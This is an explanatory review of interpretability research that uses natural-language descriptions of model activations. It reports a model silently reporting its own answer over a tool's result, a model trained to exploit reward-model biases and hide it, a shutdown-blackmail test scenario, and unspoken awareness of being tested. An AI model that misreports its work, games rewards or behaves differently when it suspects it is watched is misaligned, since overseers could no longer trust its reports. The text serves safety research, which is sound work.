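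The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one estimate from the other, and used the difference d to steer the model at the line break:

h ← h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of h. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

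The result shows that the difference between the two descriptions corresponds to something that affects the rhyme. It doesn't show that the rest of the description is right, and the description included an invented quotation, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that has nothing to do with the couplet. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used a layer involved in planning that had been studied earlier.

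The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just make that word more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment partly addresses this. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common, and worked better than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't include any odd number, so it can't have worked by directly promoting a particular answer.

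Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but argue that it need not be a belief. The steering could instead be acting on a representation of the instructions or on a tendency towards one kind of answer. The experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

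### The model's 491 and the tool's 492

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. A reader of the reply would assume 491 came from the tool.

The descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which had earlier been used to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. The graph showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. Both the model's own result and the tool's 492 contributed to the answer it wrote, but its own result contributed more strongly.

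Here the descriptions supplied an explanation that the model's own text omitted. However, the graph doesn't confirm their mentions of deception, which appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That is a reasonable interpretation of the timing, but the graph can't test it because it traces where the digits came from.

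Descriptions can also suggest explanations nobody has thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers, and they found such examples. Nobody had to ask about Russian to get these descriptions, so the idea couldn't have come from a question, as it might with an oracle.

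### Awareness of a test that the model doesn't mention

A description is harder to check when no independent record exists. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude recognises that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. In one simulated scenario, Claude finds material it could use to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't write that the scenario might be a test, but a description of its internal states contained the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

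To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts. They counted a transcript as aware if any of these descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, this happened on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It also happened in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, where Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in ordinary conversations with users was below 1%.

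Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and tested whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% or less in ordinary use |
| Steer towards or away from being tested | Higher or lower | As expected on all six tests |
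| Rewrite prompts to seem more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the margin of error |

In 7 of the 10 tests above 5%, the model's own text never mentioned a test, so the descriptions revealed a difference that the text didn't contain.

It is less certain what the difference represents. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing how artificial the prompt is, or its benchmark format, would respond the same way. Some of the descriptions fit that account. One description counted as showing awareness mentioned a "complex GPQA-style question", and a model can recognise the style of an exam without considering whether it is currently being tested. The steering result is harder to explain by format, because the researchers made the vector by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't.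 But that vector may represent testing as a topic rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so 26% isn't the model's estimate of the probability of a test. In the blackmail scenario, the method found awareness less often than the model wrote about it. Even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A description that doesn't mention something is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it.

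### Invented details

False claims are common enough that Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors using claims about the input text, which anyone can check. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the general subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

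Another possible way to check a claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstructor does worse, which might mean the claim was true. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to be much help in judging individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, so better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more accurate.

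Denamganaï's own experiment, which used 40 conversations and an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, shows why the check is weak. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor's estimate from the right description was closer to the activation than its estimate from a description of another conversation. But when the right description was compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the estimate from the original was closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 usable conversations, the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

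In one case, the rival only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Changing one token typically moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation, so a single false word can easily go undetected.

Dingeto tested another Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The true share could be higher, because the test often missed information known to be present, but the result suggests that the score mostly reflects the gist. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words.

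Both results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, and autoencoders for larger models may do better. The results also concern claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. Readers have less reason to trust a claim that the model is planning or hiding something, because it can't be checked this way, even though such claims are usually the ones that interest them.

### Could the description come from the text alone?

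An accurate description of a model's internal states might still give us no information beyond the text the model was given. Li and colleagues tested for *privileged information*, which is information available from the activations but not from the input. They first repeated an earlier benchmark, with questions such as which currency a country uses. They added a comparison in which the describing model was given only the original text.

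| Model | LatentQA, from activations | Patchscopes, from one activation | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The text alone was enough to match or beat both methods on average. The describing model knows which currency the United States uses, so once it has the country's name, it doesn't need the other model's knowledge. It can also get the name from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from all the activations at one layer. An ordinary model that read only this reconstructed text did about as well as LatentQA on most categories.

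In a stricter test, they trained the target model on biographies of invented people to teach it attributes such as each person's favourite food. The describing model had no access to the biographies. Given activations from prompts about these people, both methods scored 0% on every attribute.

Li and colleagues then tested the reverse case, in which the describing model had learned the biographies and the target hadn't. The describing model answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute and method, although the target's activations couldn't have supplied the answers. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But at the higher rates, the describing model was probably presenting information it had learned itself as if it came from the target.

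Karvonen and colleagues later built their own version of the test, in which the target had learned facts about made-up people and the prompt contained only a name. The open models' oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles had never been given these facts, so some of the information must have come through the activations. The secret-word result supports the same conclusion. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

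So a describing model can convey privileged information, although the zeros suggested otherwise. This doesn't show whether a particular description does so. An oracle that is right 14% of the time is often just as confident when it is wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the input as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track their autoencoders' progress.

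Their most striking result has a related weakness. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator that could read the descriptions but not the training data found this motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other tools. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it.

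But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned about the study. Li and colleagues warn that its descriptions may have come partly from what it had learned. This matters less to an investigator who wants to find out what the model has learned, since both copies learned the same things, than to one who wants to find out whether the study influenced a particular answer. A verbalizer might mention the study because it detects a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, one of the biases in the documents, whether or not the activation it is describing represents the study.

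### Are the described states real?

*Reify This*, an essay by Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), objects more generally that interpretability research treats statistical artefacts as if they were real things, a mistake it calls reification. The essay compares this to early research on intelligence, in which psychologists gave people many different tests, found that the scores were correlated, and used factor analysis to summarise the correlations as one number. They then treated the number as a measurement of something inside people's heads.

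The essay, following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, points out that the same mathematics will extract a common factor from any collection of data, such as oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, so finding a factor doesn't show that it corresponds to anything in the world. The same objection applies to an autoencoder, because it will write a fluent description of any vector, even one that doesn't correspond to a thought or plan.

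Interventions address part of this. Researchers can change an activation and watch what the model does, which they can't do with the factor behind a person's test scores. If "rabbit" in the description were only a by-product of the method, we wouldn't expect the edit to "mouse" to change the rhyme in the predicted way. The reward experiment also compared the edit with a random vector, which makes it less likely that any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. At least in these cases, the vectors correspond to something that affects the output.

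Researchers can change a state and measure the effect, but several descriptions of the state can fit the same effect. A state that makes Opus 4.6 write "mouse" could be a plan to end the line with that word, a theme of small animals, or a general preference for the word. Researchers can distinguish some of these with further experiments, for instance by checking whether the words leading up to the rhyme also change to suit the new ending. It is less clear what experiment would distinguish a belief about being tested from recognition of a typical test prompt.

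The objection applies more strongly to the English wording than to the vectors. Words such as "suspects" and "wants" don't come from the activations alone. They also come from the verbalizer's earlier training on human writing, which includes descriptions of minds, and from its warm start, which used summaries by a model that had to imagine what another model was thinking about. Training then rewards such words when they help the reconstructor estimate the activation more closely, whether or not "suspects" accurately describes what the model is doing.
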